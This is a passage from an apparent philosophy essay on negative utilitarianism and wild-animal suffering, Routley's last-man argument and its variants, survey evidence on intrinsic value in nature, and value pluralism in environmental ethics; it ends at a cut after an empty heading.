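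The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, explains a similar reaction differently. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, the people's happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room, and readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks readers react this way because the city wrongs the child by using her, whatever the totals of happiness and misery. When he imagines that she is in a distant country, suffering for unrelated reasons, and that rescuing her would destroy the city's happiness, he no longer feels that the city must make the sacrifice. Forcing a frightened child onto a ride may be wrong in a similar way. Nobody forces frogs to live in a wetland, so we can learn less from the roller coaster example about suffering in nature.

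Mogensen also gives an argument for the threshold view that doesn't rely on such stories. It starts from two claims that many people find plausible. The first is that some number of lives of unrelieved agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The second is that, however many happy lives we add to the world, we make it worse if we also add enough of these slightly bad lives.

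The first claim implies that even a single life of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than a thousand of them, ten billion lives of agony would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, which the claim rules out. By the second claim, for any number of happy lives, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them. Since one life of agony is worse than all of those slightly bad lives, no number of happy lives can make up for it.

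The proof also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "better than" is transitive, and that the value of adding a life doesn't depend on who else exists. Mogensen examines what we would have to give up to avoid the conclusion, which he does not endorse. One way to avoid it is to say that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad ones could outweigh them.

### Does happiness count for nothing?

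Ord imagines a utopia with no suffering, whose people are about to lose almost all their joy and keep only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. Strict negative utilitarianism implies that it doesn't matter whether anyone prevents this. Thomas Hurka, quoted by Knutsson and Vinding, makes a similar objection. If we could create billions of ecstatically happy people, but doing so would cause one brief toothache, a strict negative utilitarian would say we shouldn't, which Hurka calls absurd.

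Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's critique that Ord's story relies on our dislike of loss. Vinding proposes that we instead imagine starting with no world and choosing whether to create the blissful one or one whose people are perfectly untroubled and miss nothing. Vinding sees nothing clearly wrong with choosing the untroubled world. This weakens Ord's example, though many people would still choose the blissful world if it had no downside.

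Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, goes further and denies that there are any positive experiences. He reports that he mainly felt relief at what other people would call the high points of his life. He allows that others may describe their experiences differently and is unsure what more could be said to settle the matter. His own experience is therefore a weak basis for concluding that the joy of other people and animals counts for nothing.

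The toothache is no problem for the threshold view, because it isn't extreme. Ord argues against the view with a chain of pains that runs from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If enough of the milder pains could always be as bad as one pain a step above, then enough pinpricks would be as bad as agony. To avoid this, the threshold view needs a step where no number of the slightly milder pains is as bad as one of the worse pains. Ord describes the worse pain as infinitely worse. Vinding rightly objects that this assumes badness behaves like ordinary numbers, but the awkward step remains without that assumption. A better answer is that the threshold lies where sufferers start to judge that nothing could make up for their pain, since a small change in pain might produce a large change in judgement. We would have to guess where the line falls for a frog, which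 makes no such judgements.

Ord objects that the weighted view lacks a suitable scale, because suffering and happiness have no natural common unit. If a unit of suffering is defined as the amount that morally cancels a unit of happiness, giving suffering extra weight makes no sense. Suppose instead that the units measure how much each experience adds to or takes from an individual's life, and that everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. If suffering has a weight of three, the exchange has a value of 10 − 15 = −5, so on the weighted view a change that benefits everyone is bad. Adelstein criticised pluralists for violating the Pareto principle in the same way. A welfarist who relies on that criticism cannot consistently give suffering extra weight on this scale.

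Tomasik (2013), in *Negative-leaning utilitarianism as classical utilitarianism*, avoids the problem by denying that negative-leaning utilitarians give suffering extra weight. Every utilitarian has to decide how much different experiences matter, and negative-leaning ones judge extreme suffering to be worse than others do. On this reading, the person who counted the wetland's suffering double thinks it was 160 units to begin with, and the disagreement is about how bad an animal's worst hours are.

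### A painless end to all life

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill all humans instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. A strict negative utilitarian would therefore have a duty to use it, and Smart assumed we would call this wicked. He doubted that Popper's other two principles would help, because anyone who took reducing suffering seriously would override them.

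The objection also threatens the threshold view. On this view, if even one future life will be bad enough, it would be better if nobody were born again. Setting the threshold extremely low may not avoid this conclusion. Mogensen cites an estimate that ten billion billion billion people may be expected to live in the future, and among so many even a very rare horror is likely to happen. On the weighted view, whether it would be better if nobody were born again depends on the totals of suffering and happiness, as it did for the wetland.

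Defenders can reply, as Johannsen does about destroying habitats, that rights forbid killing even when it would make the world better. Knutsson and Vinding add that if welfare depends partly on whether people get what they want, even a painless death can harm someone who wants to live. In *Exit Duty Generator*, the philosopher Matti Häyry (2023) tries to avoid a duty to end all life by basing his theory on needs, including the need not to suffer, rather than on the usual concern with suffering alone.

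Knutsson argues that the objection is no less serious for ordinary utilitarians, who would have to approve of painlessly killing everyone if the killer could replace us with beings whose total welfare was even slightly higher. He finds this worse, because killing to prevent suffering, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, whereas killing to make room for happier beings is not. He suggests that a pluralist who valued beauty could face a similar charge, for approving the replacement of our world by a happier and more beautiful one. This is a fair answer to utilitarians who think the objection favours their own theory, but it doesn't help someone choose between the strict view and a morality that forbids killing.

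Practical replies are weaker because Smart asked what would be right if killing all humans or all animals did reduce suffering. The replies give good reasons to doubt that it ever would. If someone killed all humans, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them, and if someone killed all animals, new ones might evolve.

A rule against killing also doesn't remove the judgement that a painless end to all life would be better. Suppose an asteroid is about to end all life painlessly, and somebody could deflect it without sacrificing anything. Letting it hit would not be killing in the way that firing Smart's weapon would. But if only suffering counts, letting it hit would be better, and most people would find that as hard to accept as firing the weapon. Someone with a suffering-focused view can still want to deflect the asteroid because people wish to live, or because humanity's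 survival matters for some other reason, but she then has to grant that something besides suffering counts.

### When the last of a species dies

Suppose that a species of rush grows only in the invented wetland. Draining the land would wipe it out without changing any number in the table. The writer Matt Ball (2025), in *Where I Part Ways with Most of My Readers + My Doubts*, calls even a planet morally irrelevant in itself. If the wetland also had its own species of frog, the deaths of the last hundred would count no more than the deaths of a hundred frogs of a common species. Sentientists who weigh happiness and suffering equally would agree about both species but reach a different verdict on the habitat.

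That verdict also depends on what replaces the wetland. Suppose the drained land becomes a field whose mice and birds have 50 units of happiness and 60 of suffering a year. With equal weights, draining is a loss of 30, because the balance falls from +20 to −10. With suffering doubled, the wetland scores −60 and the field −70, so draining turns from a gain of 60 into a loss of 10. If only suffering counts, draining is still a gain, but of 20 instead of 80. A crowded pig farm on the same land could easily contain more suffering than the wetland did, and then even the strictest negative utilitarian would prefer the wetland.

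## The last-person argument for value in nature itself

When the invented wetland loses its only species of rush, ordinary and negative utilitarians see no loss unless a person or animal is worse off without the plant. Many environmental philosophers think this is a mistake. Their best-known argument is a story about the end of humanity, which Richard Routley, the critic of "human chauvinism", presented to the World Congress of Philosophy in 1973. Routley later took the surname Sylvan, so some writers credit the story to Sylvan.

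### The last man and the last people

Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, imagines one man who has survived the collapse of the world system and sets about "eliminating, as far as he can, every living thing, animal or plant". Routley claims that the man acts wrongly even if he kills painlessly, as in the best abattoirs.

Routley attacked a principle he found at the core of Western ethics, that people may do whatever they like provided they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably. The last man has no other people to harm, and if harming an animal means making it suffer, he harms no animals either. The principle therefore permits what he does, so if he acts wrongly, the principle is false.

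Adding a ban on wilfully destroying natural resources would not repair the principle, as Routley's other story, about the last people, shows. Radiation has made everyone sterile, and a large population knows that it will be the last. These people humanely kill every wild animal, empty the seas of fish, farm all the arable land intensively and replace the remaining forests with quarries or plantations. They are not vandals, since they may believe that this is the way to salvation, be meeting reasonable needs, or be keeping everyone busy so that they worry less about extinction. Routley thought that they too behave badly, because they will leave behind an ugly and largely wrecked world.

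Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, points out that when the philosopher J. Baird Callicott retold the story in 1979, he had the last people destroy nature out of bitterness, a motive that isn't in Routley's text. The change matters because bitter people gain nothing worth having, whereas Routley's last people gain something real. Anyone who condemns Routley's last people therefore has to think that wild animals and forests can be worth more than those gains, while condemning the last man requires only thinking that a living world is better than a dead one.

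Lamb also shows that Routley claimed less in 1973 than people usually suppose. Routley concluded that ethics needs environmental grounds for judging what people do, but not that nature has value for its own sake. Routley and Val Routley, later known as Val Plumwood, drew that conclusion in a much longer paper in 1980.

### Moore's two worlds

G. E. Moore had used a similar thought experiment seventy years earlier, in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Henry Sidgwick had written that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings, and Moore replied that he did. He asked readers to imagine a world with everything they most admire, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, all in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world they could conceive, "simply one heap of filth". Even if no human being had ever seen either world or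 ever could, Moore thought it better that the beautiful one should exist, and that we should do what we could to produce it rather than the other.

Moore called this the method of isolation. We imagine a thing existing alone and ask whether its existence would still be good, to find out whether it has final value. It can't be useful to anyone in that situation, so any value it still has must be its own. Routley's stories do much the same by removing everyone who could use what the last people destroy.

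Moore later changed his mind. Even in *Principia Ethica* he thought unseen beauty had negligible value compared with the enjoyment of beauty. By 1912 it seemed to him that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having some experience. This shows that a careful philosopher can find his first judgement compelling and later give it up, though not that the judgement was wrong.

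### From "wrong" to "valuable"

Suppose that the last man does act wrongly. It takes a further step to conclude that nature has final value. The philosophers Martin Peterson and Per Sandin spelled out the reasoning in *The last man argument revisited* (2013), which Kaarlaakso (2025), in *Vain yksi heistä selviytyi*, a Finnish thesis on the argument, summarises as follows:

1. The last man acts wrongly when he deliberately destroys nature.
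2. Nothing else explains why this is wrong.
3. If it is wrong to destroy something deliberately, and nothing else explains why, then that thing has value beyond its usefulness.
4. So something in nature has value beyond its usefulness.

The Routleys never stated the principle in line 3, but their argument needs it. The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing else explains why the last person's act is wrong, so critics who share Routley's judgement look for another explanation.

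In 1978 Robert Elliot found a welfarist reply to the last-man argument. On one kind of utilitarianism, outcomes are better when people's wishes come true, even if the people never find out. In an example of Elliot's that Lamb quotes, if Richard Routley wants stands of mountain ash, a tall Australian eucalypt, to be there in 2078, that wish makes their survival valuable in 2078 whether or not Routley is alive. A welfarist could therefore say that the last man acts wrongly because he frustrates the wishes of the dead.

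Routley had already objected to basing nature's value on what people want. He wrote that the blue whale's survival should not depend on what humans happen to know or see on television. We can apply this objection to the last-man case by supposing that everyone who ever lived was indifferent to the forests or wanted them gone. If the last man still seems to act wrongly, the wishes of the dead cannot be the reason.

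The Routleys also had an argument that does not need a last person. *Intrinsic Value in Nature* quotes them as arguing that some things have value only as means to something else, so some things must have value in themselves. Lamb notes that this proves little about any particular thing. The means might all lead to human happiness, in which case nothing in nature would have to be valuable in itself.

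### A world with no sentient life left

The last man kills the animals as well as the plants. Sentientist welfarists can object to killing the animals without claiming that nature itself has value, because even a painless death takes away the good life an animal would have had. So the original story is an argument against human-only welfarism but not against sentientism. A strict negative utilitarian might approve of what he does, as she might of Smart's weapon, unless she also accepted a rule against killing.

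The Routleys noticed this gap. In 1980 they wrote that one of their examples, about a wilderness, would have to leave out all sentient individuals to count against animal liberationists. Other philosophers then wrote stories that leave them out.

Kaarlaakso describes two last-person cases by Robin Attfield, from 1981. In the first, a nuclear war has killed every sentient being except one person, who will die in a few minutes. This person could cut down the last elm. If left alone, the elm might save its species from extinction, but sentient life will never evolve from it. Attfield thinks cutting it down would be wrong. In the second case, the last person could instead destroy all the natural materials from which diamonds form, and Attfield sees nothing wrong with that. He concludes that a living tree has value in itself but variety in nature does not.

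Mary Anne Warren's 1983 version removes the violence. A virus has escaped from a laboratory and will kill every animal within weeks. The laboratory also holds a virus that would kill every plant, but so slowly that the last plant would die after the last animal. If somebody released it secretly, no creature would suffer from it, and nobody else would have a troubled conscience. Warren asks why we should not release it.

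Assuming that nothing else explains why the destruction is wrong, the four stories would prove different things:

| Story | What dies | What the destroyers gain | What it proves if they act wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last man | Animals and plants | Nothing that Routley mentions | Human-only welfarism is false |
| Last people | Wild animals, fish and forests | Food, work, peace of mind | Human-only welfarism is false, and wild nature can outweigh real human benefits |
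| Last elm | One tree, and its species | Nothing | All forms of welfarism are false |
| Plant virus | All plants | Nothing | All forms of welfarism are false |

Donald Scherer compared three hypothetical planets. Lifeless has no organisms. Flora has organisms that photosynthesise, repair themselves and reproduce. Fauna has others that can also move and perceive. Attfield (2008), in *The Ethics of the Environment*, expects most people to see nothing wrong in destroying Lifeless but to judge differently about Flora. If they do, they value a planet where nothing feels. Attfield admits that not everyone shares these judgements.

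### Can there be value when no one is there to value it?

Don Mannison objected in 1975 that a world without valuers has no values. Elliot answered, much as O'Neill later did, that the person who values something need not exist at the same time as the thing, so people alive today can value the elm's survival.

In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley consider a longer version of the objection, which holds that values depend on what valuers prefer, valuers' preferences depend on their own interests, and valuers are human beings, so all values depend on human interests. They accept that the argument is valid but reject its conclusion. Its weakest premise is that valuers' preferences depend on their own interests. A dying woman who wants a forest to outlive her isn't trying to benefit herself, so her valuing the forest doesn't mean its value lies in serving her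 interests.

Weber (2017), in *Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man*, argues that the last-man thought experiment faces a dilemma. If we imagine the last man too much from a human point of view, our reaction may show only what humans care about, not whether nature has value in itself. If we try to leave the human point of view entirely, words such as "good" and "wrong" stop making sense.

Weber first raised the problem in a blog post, *The Modal Last Man* (2011). Routley had suggested that a tree has value as long as someone in some possible world could value it. Weber found this too human-centred and imagined a last man who is the only possible person, so that nobody else could have valued the trees. He thought anyone who condemns Routley's last man should condemn this one too. Lamb agreed in a comment on the post, but said he could do so only because he was an actual person thinking about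 those trees. In a later paper, Weber uses Routley's own work on non-standard logic, which allows coherent reasoning about impossible situations, to describe a last man who meets both of the apparently incompatible demands.

A pluralist does not need to follow Weber that far. The dilemma is a problem only for those who want to prove that nature would have value even if valuers were impossible. Pluralists need only the more modest claim that a forest is worth preserving for its own sake, and they can make that claim from a human point of view.

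### Perhaps the last man does nothing wrong

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on consequentialism and the environment, Hiller and Kahn sort responses to Routley into three kinds. The first is to deny that the last people act wrongly. The second is to invent a new ethical theory, as Arne Naess did with deep ecology. Naess held that people who understand themselves properly realise they are one with other species, and so harm themselves when they harm other species. Hiller and Kahn find the assumptions behind this view highly disputable. The third is to adapt an older theory. Tom Regan extended Kantian respect to some animals, Thomas Hill appealed to virtue, and Aldo Leopold and Peter Singer widened the range of consequences that count.

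According to Hiller and Kahn, people who deny that the last person acts wrongly need a reason that does not already assume that only humans matter, since Routley is challenging that assumption. The philosopher Richard Chappell tries to give one in the blog post *Intrinsic Environmental Value* (2005). He imagines a future in which all sentient beings live on the moon and keep the Earth unspoilt for holidays. A huge bomb is heading for the moon, and the only way to save everyone is to divert it to the Earth, where it will wipe out all the plants. Everyone agrees that we should divert it. Chappell makes the stronger claim that there is no reason at all against diverting it, because if all the conscious beings died, the beautiful landscape left behind would have no value.

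This claim is hard to test with a case in which everyone's life is at stake. If I break a promise to save a city, I may not notice any reason against breaking it, but that does not mean the promise gave me no reason to keep it. One commenter proposed a better test, in which a second bomb will hit the Earth unless we pull another lever. Many people would pull it if they lost nothing by doing so.

Chappell's other case avoids this problem. In it, an asteroid is about to hit an unspoilt environment in a universe that will never again contain a conscious being. Chappell does not see how this could be bad in any way. A reader of the post asked how we would react if scientists found thousands of forested planets in a galaxy we will never visit. The reader thought it would be very odd to say "Oh, that's good", but much less odd if the planets were full of happy rabbits.

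The comparison with rabbits is a good objection to the view that forests are valuable in the way happiness is, so that more is always better. A pluralist can reply that some things are worth keeping even if we don't need more of them. Burning the last copy of a great book would be a loss, but few people would be delighted to learn of another million copies. The asteroid example is harder to explain away because the asteroid destroys a landscape that already exists. Pluralists have to say that this is bad, and Chappell's readers may disagree.

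Mannison asked early on what we could say to a large group of people who did not share Routley's reaction. We cannot just call them morally immature, and a survey could show which answer is more common but not which is right. The same applies to people who share Chappell's reaction. If two people have thought clearly about the elm and still disagree, the thought experiment gives neither of them a further argument.

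### Blaming the destroyer's character

Many critics agree that the last man acts wrongly but think the wrong lies in his character, not in the loss of what he destroys. John Passmore and Thomas Hill suggested that he falls short of a human ideal. Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it damages our disposition to treat other people well. But the last man will never meet another person, so Kant's reasoning does not easily explain why his cruelty matters. Virtue ethicists avoid this problem by treating cruelty and wanton destruction as vices in themselves.

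Attfield reports a common answer, that something beyond the recklessness itself must make it wrong to be reckless. Somebody who smashes pebbles with a hammer may be wasting time but isn't wicked. If smashing the last elm shows a worse character, the difference must come from something about elms. A virtue ethicist might say that decent people respond to living or beautiful things with care, but the natural explanation of why they are right to do so is that such things are worth caring about.

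Altshuler, in *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, agrees that virtuous people recognise what is valuable, but looks for an explanation that starts from human nature. On the traditional view, a virtue helps its possessor to live well, but Altshuler finds it unclear whether environmental virtues do. A city dweller who cares about rainforests in Brazil and oil drilling in Alaska may only have more to worry about. Altshuler proposes that we have a duty to experience nature as making demands on us, although our direct duties are only to human beings. This duty would condemn the last man without giving the elm any value of its own, which makes the proposal an alternative to pluralism. Its success depends on whether a human being who never felt such demands would be failing at something important.

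This reply works less well against Routley's last people, because they have reasonable motives. The Routleys also described an Aboriginal community with a sacred place. If the community died out, people who value the place only for its usefulness might feel free to mine the uranium underneath, but the community's members would believe that the obligation to the place outlasts them. Lamb notes that this story relies on our sympathy with the community, not on dislike of a destroyer. One weakness is that we may only be respecting the wishes of the dead.

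Peterson and Sandin try to show that Routley's stories are unreliable by changing details that should not matter if nature has value of its own. According to Kaarlaakso, they find that the last man's act seems less wrong if nature would soon perish anyway, if the living things are on a distant planet, or if his motives are better.

Two of these results are less damaging than they look. Someone who destroys a valuable forest a week before a natural catastrophe would have destroyed it anyway removes much less value than someone who destroys one that would have stood for ten thousand years. A better motive can also make a person less blameworthy without making the forest less valuable, just as it can when the victim is a human being. Distance is more troubling, because a forest should not lose value by being far away. But people also tend to feel less about distant human beings, and few would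 conclude that those people matter less. Kaarlaakso adds that in some of these cases the last man only fails to prevent the destruction, which could also explain a weaker reaction. Kaarlaakso also argues that nobody has shown that most readers react as Peterson and Sandin expect.

### Blaming our habits

Another explanation, given by several of Chappell's readers, is that we can't follow the story's instructions. We have learned to condemn people who destroy forests in a world where this nearly always hurts someone, and we may go on condemning them when a philosopher tells us that no one will be hurt. Altshuler similarly suggests that readers may not be able to put future generations out of their minds just because the story leaves them out. Altshuler adds that it can feel wrong to take apart an old car, and that this feeling persists even though it seems silly on reflection.

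Defenders can reply that habit does not predict the pattern of our reactions very well. People find diamonds useful and beautiful, and it is ordinarily wrong to destroy someone's diamonds, yet Attfield sees nothing wrong with the last person destroying them. If habit alone explained our reaction to the elm, we might expect a similar reaction to the diamonds. But this reply isn't decisive, because clearing forests kills animals and ruins livelihoods, so we may have learned a much stronger aversion to destroying trees than to destroying diamonds.

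Altshuler also asks what kind of wrong the last man does. If he defaced Picasso's *Guernica*, that would seem objectionable too. So either paintings share whatever status whales have, which seems more than environmentalists need, or whales have only the status of paintings, which seems too little. The answer is simple for whales, since they can suffer. For the elm, the comparison with a painting may be about right. H. J. McCloskey made it in 1965, before Routley's story existed, when he wrote that even the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, without having any duty to the painting.

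### What people say when someone asks them

Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco (2022), in *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings explains the sense of moral duty*, presented a version of the last-person story to 1,508 people in Singapore, chosen to match the population by age, gender, race, income and region. Participants first rated their agreement with statements that ecosystems, sentient organisms and non-sentient organisms are valuable in themselves. They also rated statements about people's relationship with them, for example that they form part of the participant's sense of identity.

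All the participants then read about a world war that kills every human being but one and leaves other living things unharmed. The last human sets a device and dies soon afterwards, and 1,000 months (about 83 years) after it was set, the device destroys all life as planned. In one version, humans had depended on nature before the war, as they do today, and in the other they no longer did. Lan and colleagues tested whether people condemn the destruction because of humanity's special relationship with nature. If so, participants who read that humans had depended on nature should have condemned it more strongly.

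The average ratings were nearly the same for both versions. On a scale from one to seven, where seven meant strong agreement that the last human had acted wrongly, they were 5.37 with dependence and 5.39 without. The participants' beliefs about value predicted their answers much better. Lan and colleagues compared six statistical models, each with a different set of beliefs, using a score on which lower numbers mean a better balance of fit and simplicity. The model using the belief that sentient organisms are valuable in themselves did best, at 4,381. The models using the same belief about non-sentient organisms and about ecosystems scored 4,441 and 4,486. The three models using people's relationships with nature did far worse, scoring between 4,719 and 4,782.

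Lan and colleagues conclude that concern for animals may strengthen people's sense of duty to conserve nature and need not compete with it. The experiment gives this some support. It cannot show whether people think plants matter in themselves, because the device also kills all the animals, which a sentientist would condemn. Even so, beliefs about plants and ecosystems predicted the answers nearly as well as beliefs about animals did. To separate concern for plants from concern for animals, someone would have to run the experiment with Warren's plant virus.

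One result supports the suspicion that readers cannot set real life aside. Participants who agreed more strongly that humans fully depend on nature in real life were more likely to condemn the last human. This was equally true of those who had read that humans no longer depended on nature, though nobody was left to depend on it in either version. These participants may have been reacting to what such destruction would mean in the real world. They may also have cared more about nature, and so been more likely both to say that humans depend on it and to condemn its destruction.

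The Conversation's *Does nature have value beyond what it provides humans?* reports that more than 82% of Ohio residents acknowledged the intrinsic value of wildlife, as did 81% of people in a national US survey. Hunters and non-hunters, and rich and poor, gave broadly similar answers. These figures are strong evidence against the claim that people care about nature only for what it does for them. They are much weaker evidence that people value plants this way, because many people take "wildlife" to mean animals such as deer and eagles. Someone who believed that animals matter but plants don't could also have said yes.

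Such surveys cannot show whether nature has final value, but they can indicate how many people share the judgement from which Routley's argument starts. He expected his readers to accept it, and if most people had rejected it, pluralists would have had to explain why. The evidence suggests that the judgement is widespread when animals die. However, Altshuler reports that many students see nothing wrong in most of the cases, and neither the Singapore experiment nor the American surveys tested a world that contained only plants.

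### Which part of nature has the value?

The last man destroys individual organisms, species and ecosystems at once, so condemning him does not show which of them has value. Attfield's elm does not settle this either, because it is both a living tree and the last of its kind. We could ask whether the last man would also do wrong by felling one birch in a forest of millions. If felling the birch seems harmless and felling the last elm does not, the species is what matters. If both seem wrong, biocentrists may be right that each living thing counts.

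Holists place at least some of nature's value in wholes, such as species and ecosystems. Leopold judged acts by whether they help keep the living community intact, stable and beautiful, and he counted soil and water as part of that community. On this view the last man does wrong because he leaves no community, and somebody who released Warren's plant virus would do wrong too. Hiller and Kahn call Leopold's principle very radical, because most human activity disrupts some living system. By that principle alone, a farmer who ploughs a meadow to feed a family would be acting wrongly, so a pluralist who follows Leopold has to count human needs as well.

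Callicott, who developed Leopold's idea into a theory, wrote in 1979 that he had found no major European ethical system that could explain what is wrong in Routley's stories. Lan and colleagues count him among those who argued that the interests of the whole community should override those of its members. That kind of view provoked the charge of "eco-fascism". Following the Scottish philosopher David Hume, Callicott starts with human feelings to explain where the value comes from. Someone who wants to be healthy and learns that smoking causes cancer has a reason to stop smoking. In the same way, someone who cares about her community and learns from ecology that it includes the forest has a reason to protect the forest.

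The implications are less clear for a last man who feels nothing for the forest. Callicott can say that we have such feelings and judge him by them. Lamb gave Weber a similar answer about the only possible person. But if we had evolved without these feelings, we would have no basis for condemning him.

Holmes Rolston, by contrast, finds it implausible that our minds create the value we find in nature, because all we contribute is our recognition of it. On his account, the elm would be valuable even if no one had ever cared for elms. This lets us condemn the last man even if no one shares our feelings, but it does not explain why something's value gives us a duty to protect it. Altshuler points out that plague bacteria and viruses are also products of nature, and that even if they have some value, this alone does not show that we must leave them alone. Attfield objects that Rolston does not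 explain why the integrity of an ecosystem should give us a reason to act, and that ecologists no longer agree on what makes something one ecosystem rather than two.

The last-person case shows a difference between valuing species and valuing ecosystems. After the last people die, wild plants will spread over their untended plantations and fields, and over a few centuries stable, healthy new forests may grow. If healthy ecosystems were all that mattered, the last people would have done mostly temporary damage. But the extinct species will not come back, and neither will the particular forests that grew up over thousands of years. Anyone who thinks the last people caused a permanent loss, beyond the animals' welfare, must therefore value particular species or places, and not only healthy ecosystems.

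## How pluralists weigh nature against welfare

When protecting nature would reduce the welfare of people or animals, pluralists have to say how much nature's own value counts against that welfare. Someone can condemn Routley's last man for felling the last elm without knowing how to weigh the two, because the last man gains nothing from what he destroys. But a farmer who clears a hectare of rainforest gains food and income, and a government that drains a wetland may spare many animals a painful life.

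### What value pluralists claim

Value pluralists about the environment make two claims. The first is that some part of nature, such as a species or an ecosystem, has final value, so its loss makes the world worse even if no person or animal is worse off. The second is that welfare also matters for its own sake, and neither value derives from the other. A person could therefore know exactly how well every sentient being fares in two outcomes without knowing which outcome is better. Neither claim settles how much nature's value counts, where value ultimately comes from, or whether an ecosystem can be wronged.

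Philosophers also use "pluralism" for other views. O'Neill, Holland and Light (2008), in *Environmental Values*, point out that a welfarist can be a pluralist about what makes a life good, counting knowledge, friendship and autonomy as separate ingredients. They doubt that even pleasure is a single thing, since a cold drink after a hot walk and the sight of buzzards circling overhead don't seem to share a quantity that we could add up. People who hold such views are still welfarists, because they think a forest matters only through the lives of those who use it, enjoy it or live in it.

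One can also be a pluralist about moral theories. Christopher Stone, who argued that trees should have legal standing, suggested that a senator might rightly reason as a utilitarian when making laws but not when dealing with family and friends, or when deciding whether to poke out a pigeon's eyes. Callicott mocked this as an invitation to use one theory for friends and neighbours, another for fellow citizens, and so on up to a ninth for the planet. Attfield objected that such a pluralist will often find the same action both right and wrong. Carter (2005), in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory*, replies that these criticisms apply, if at all, only to people who combine several theories or principles. A value pluralist judges all outcomes in the same way, taking more than one value into account.

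Brennan's *Moral Pluralism and the Environment* (1992) defends a view closer to Stone's. Someone deciding whether to allow a leisure development on old farmland will think about jobs, the needs of nearby towns, the local ecosystem, beauty and the history of the place. Brennan holds that no single theory gives the one correct view of even one such decision. A value pluralist can accept or reject this claim.

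### When nature matters because people care

A pluralist may believe that nothing would have value if nobody had ever cared about anything, but she denies that the only reason to protect a forest is to satisfy the people who care about it. Newman's *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy* illustrates the view she rejects with a coffee cup that a woman used every day until she died. On that view, smashing the cup wrongs the grieving child who kept it, but if the child stopped caring about the cup, there would be no reason left to spare it. Economists treat forests the same way when they measure existence value, because they ask how much people actually care.

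McShane (2007) argues in *Why Environmental Ethics Shouldn't Give Up on Intrinsic Value* that to say something has intrinsic value is to say how we have reason to care about it. On this account, we would still have reason to care about an ancient forest even if nobody visited or thought about it for a generation.

Many recent policy documents also mention "relational values", the value of people's relationships with particular parts of nature. O'Neill, Holland and Light quote a letter from a villager in western India who faced displacement by the Sardar Sarovar Dam. The state had offered compensation for land, and the villager asked the chief minister what price it would put on the river, the forest, the villagers' gods and the joy of living beside the water. Payment for lost fish or timber does not cover such losses, because the villagers cannot replace that river with another.

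These are still losses to the villagers, so a welfarist can count them in full. If the villagers had all moved away happily and forgotten the river, there would be no relationship left for the dam to damage. A pluralist would still count the flooding of a living river as a loss. Pluralists can also recognise relational values, but someone who recognises only those values is not a pluralist in the sense used here.

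The Nature Futures Framework, a planning tool used by IPBES, the scientific body that advises governments on biodiversity, represents these ideas as a triangle. The corners stand for valuing nature for itself, for its usefulness to society, and as part of culture, and people can place themselves anywhere in between. Woodhouse (2026), in *Conceptualizing Irreconcilable Disagreements in the Nature Futures Framework*, objects that there is no halfway point between thinking nature merely useful and thinking it more than useful. Policies can differ by degree, for example in how much land they set aside, but this question has only two answers. Woodhouse is right about that, but someone who thinks nature more than useful still has to decide how much its value counts, which does vary by degree. One pluralist might value a wetland as highly as 1 unit of animal welfare, and another as highly as 600.

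### Newman's reply to the Conguillío Statement

In *The Conguillío Statement on the values and responsibilities of ecologists*, Arnillas, Stotz and colleagues set out what scientists from 15 countries agreed on when they met in Chile in February 2024 to discuss the duties of their profession. They describe taking care of nature as ecologists' collective duty and list considering "the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems" among ecologists' general responsibilities, but they do not argue that ecosystems have such value.

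In 2026 Newman replied that the claim needs a defence to support duties that bind everyone. An ecosystem lacks interests, and it also lacks the other properties, such as reason or a unified mental life, that philosophers usually use to explain why a being can be wronged. The ecologists also write that ecosystems need space and resources to thrive. If they mean that things can go well for an ecosystem, they have assumed that it has welfare. If they mean only that it can be stable and resilient, they have described how it works without showing why it matters.

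Newman also denies that being natural makes a thing good. An ecosystem that consists of valuable animals, or produces them, need not have value of its own, just as a workshop that makes fine violins need not be worth keeping for its own sake. Rarity may strengthen an existing reason to protect something, but it isn't a reason by itself.

Brennan had accepted much of this in 1992, dismissing a good deal of the writing about healthy and flourishing ecosystems as nonsense. Brennan thought philosophers wrote this way out of habit. In the main moral theories, only beings with interests matter, so philosophers who wanted to protect forests felt they had to attribute interests to them. Brennan concluded that a thing can matter without having interests.

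Newman's list of properties cannot show that Brennan is wrong, because a pluralist doesn't have to say that ecosystems can be wronged. In the earlier version of the reply, Newman grants that there could be value that doesn't depend on anyone's welfare, but asks what it would be based on and how it would create duties. A pluralist can point to a forest's age, its complexity and the variety of its species, and to the common though not universal reaction to the last elm.

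### The dilemma about whose interests win

Newman's objection to pluralists is about conflicts between values. In the imagined rainforest reserve, managers ban an Indigenous community from hunting and clearing land. The community clears only small plots, gathers plants for medicine and ceremony, and sees the forest as its home, its ancestor and a record of its past. The example is meant to show what follows if the forest and the community both have value of their own and a decision can protect only one. Newman does not suggest that such communities usually damage forests, or that people and forests cannot coexist.

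If human interests always outweigh a forest's own value, that value never changes what anybody does, and mentioning it seems pointless. If the forest's value sometimes outweighs human interests, pluralists have to say which ones and why.

Newman has become more careful about what this proves. Newman titled the first version of the reply *No, ecosystems do not have intrinsic value!* and wrote in a heading of a later version that pluralism undermines itself. In the latest version, Newman says the concern is not a rejection of pluralism and shows only that pluralists need an account of how much each value weighs.

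### If people always come first

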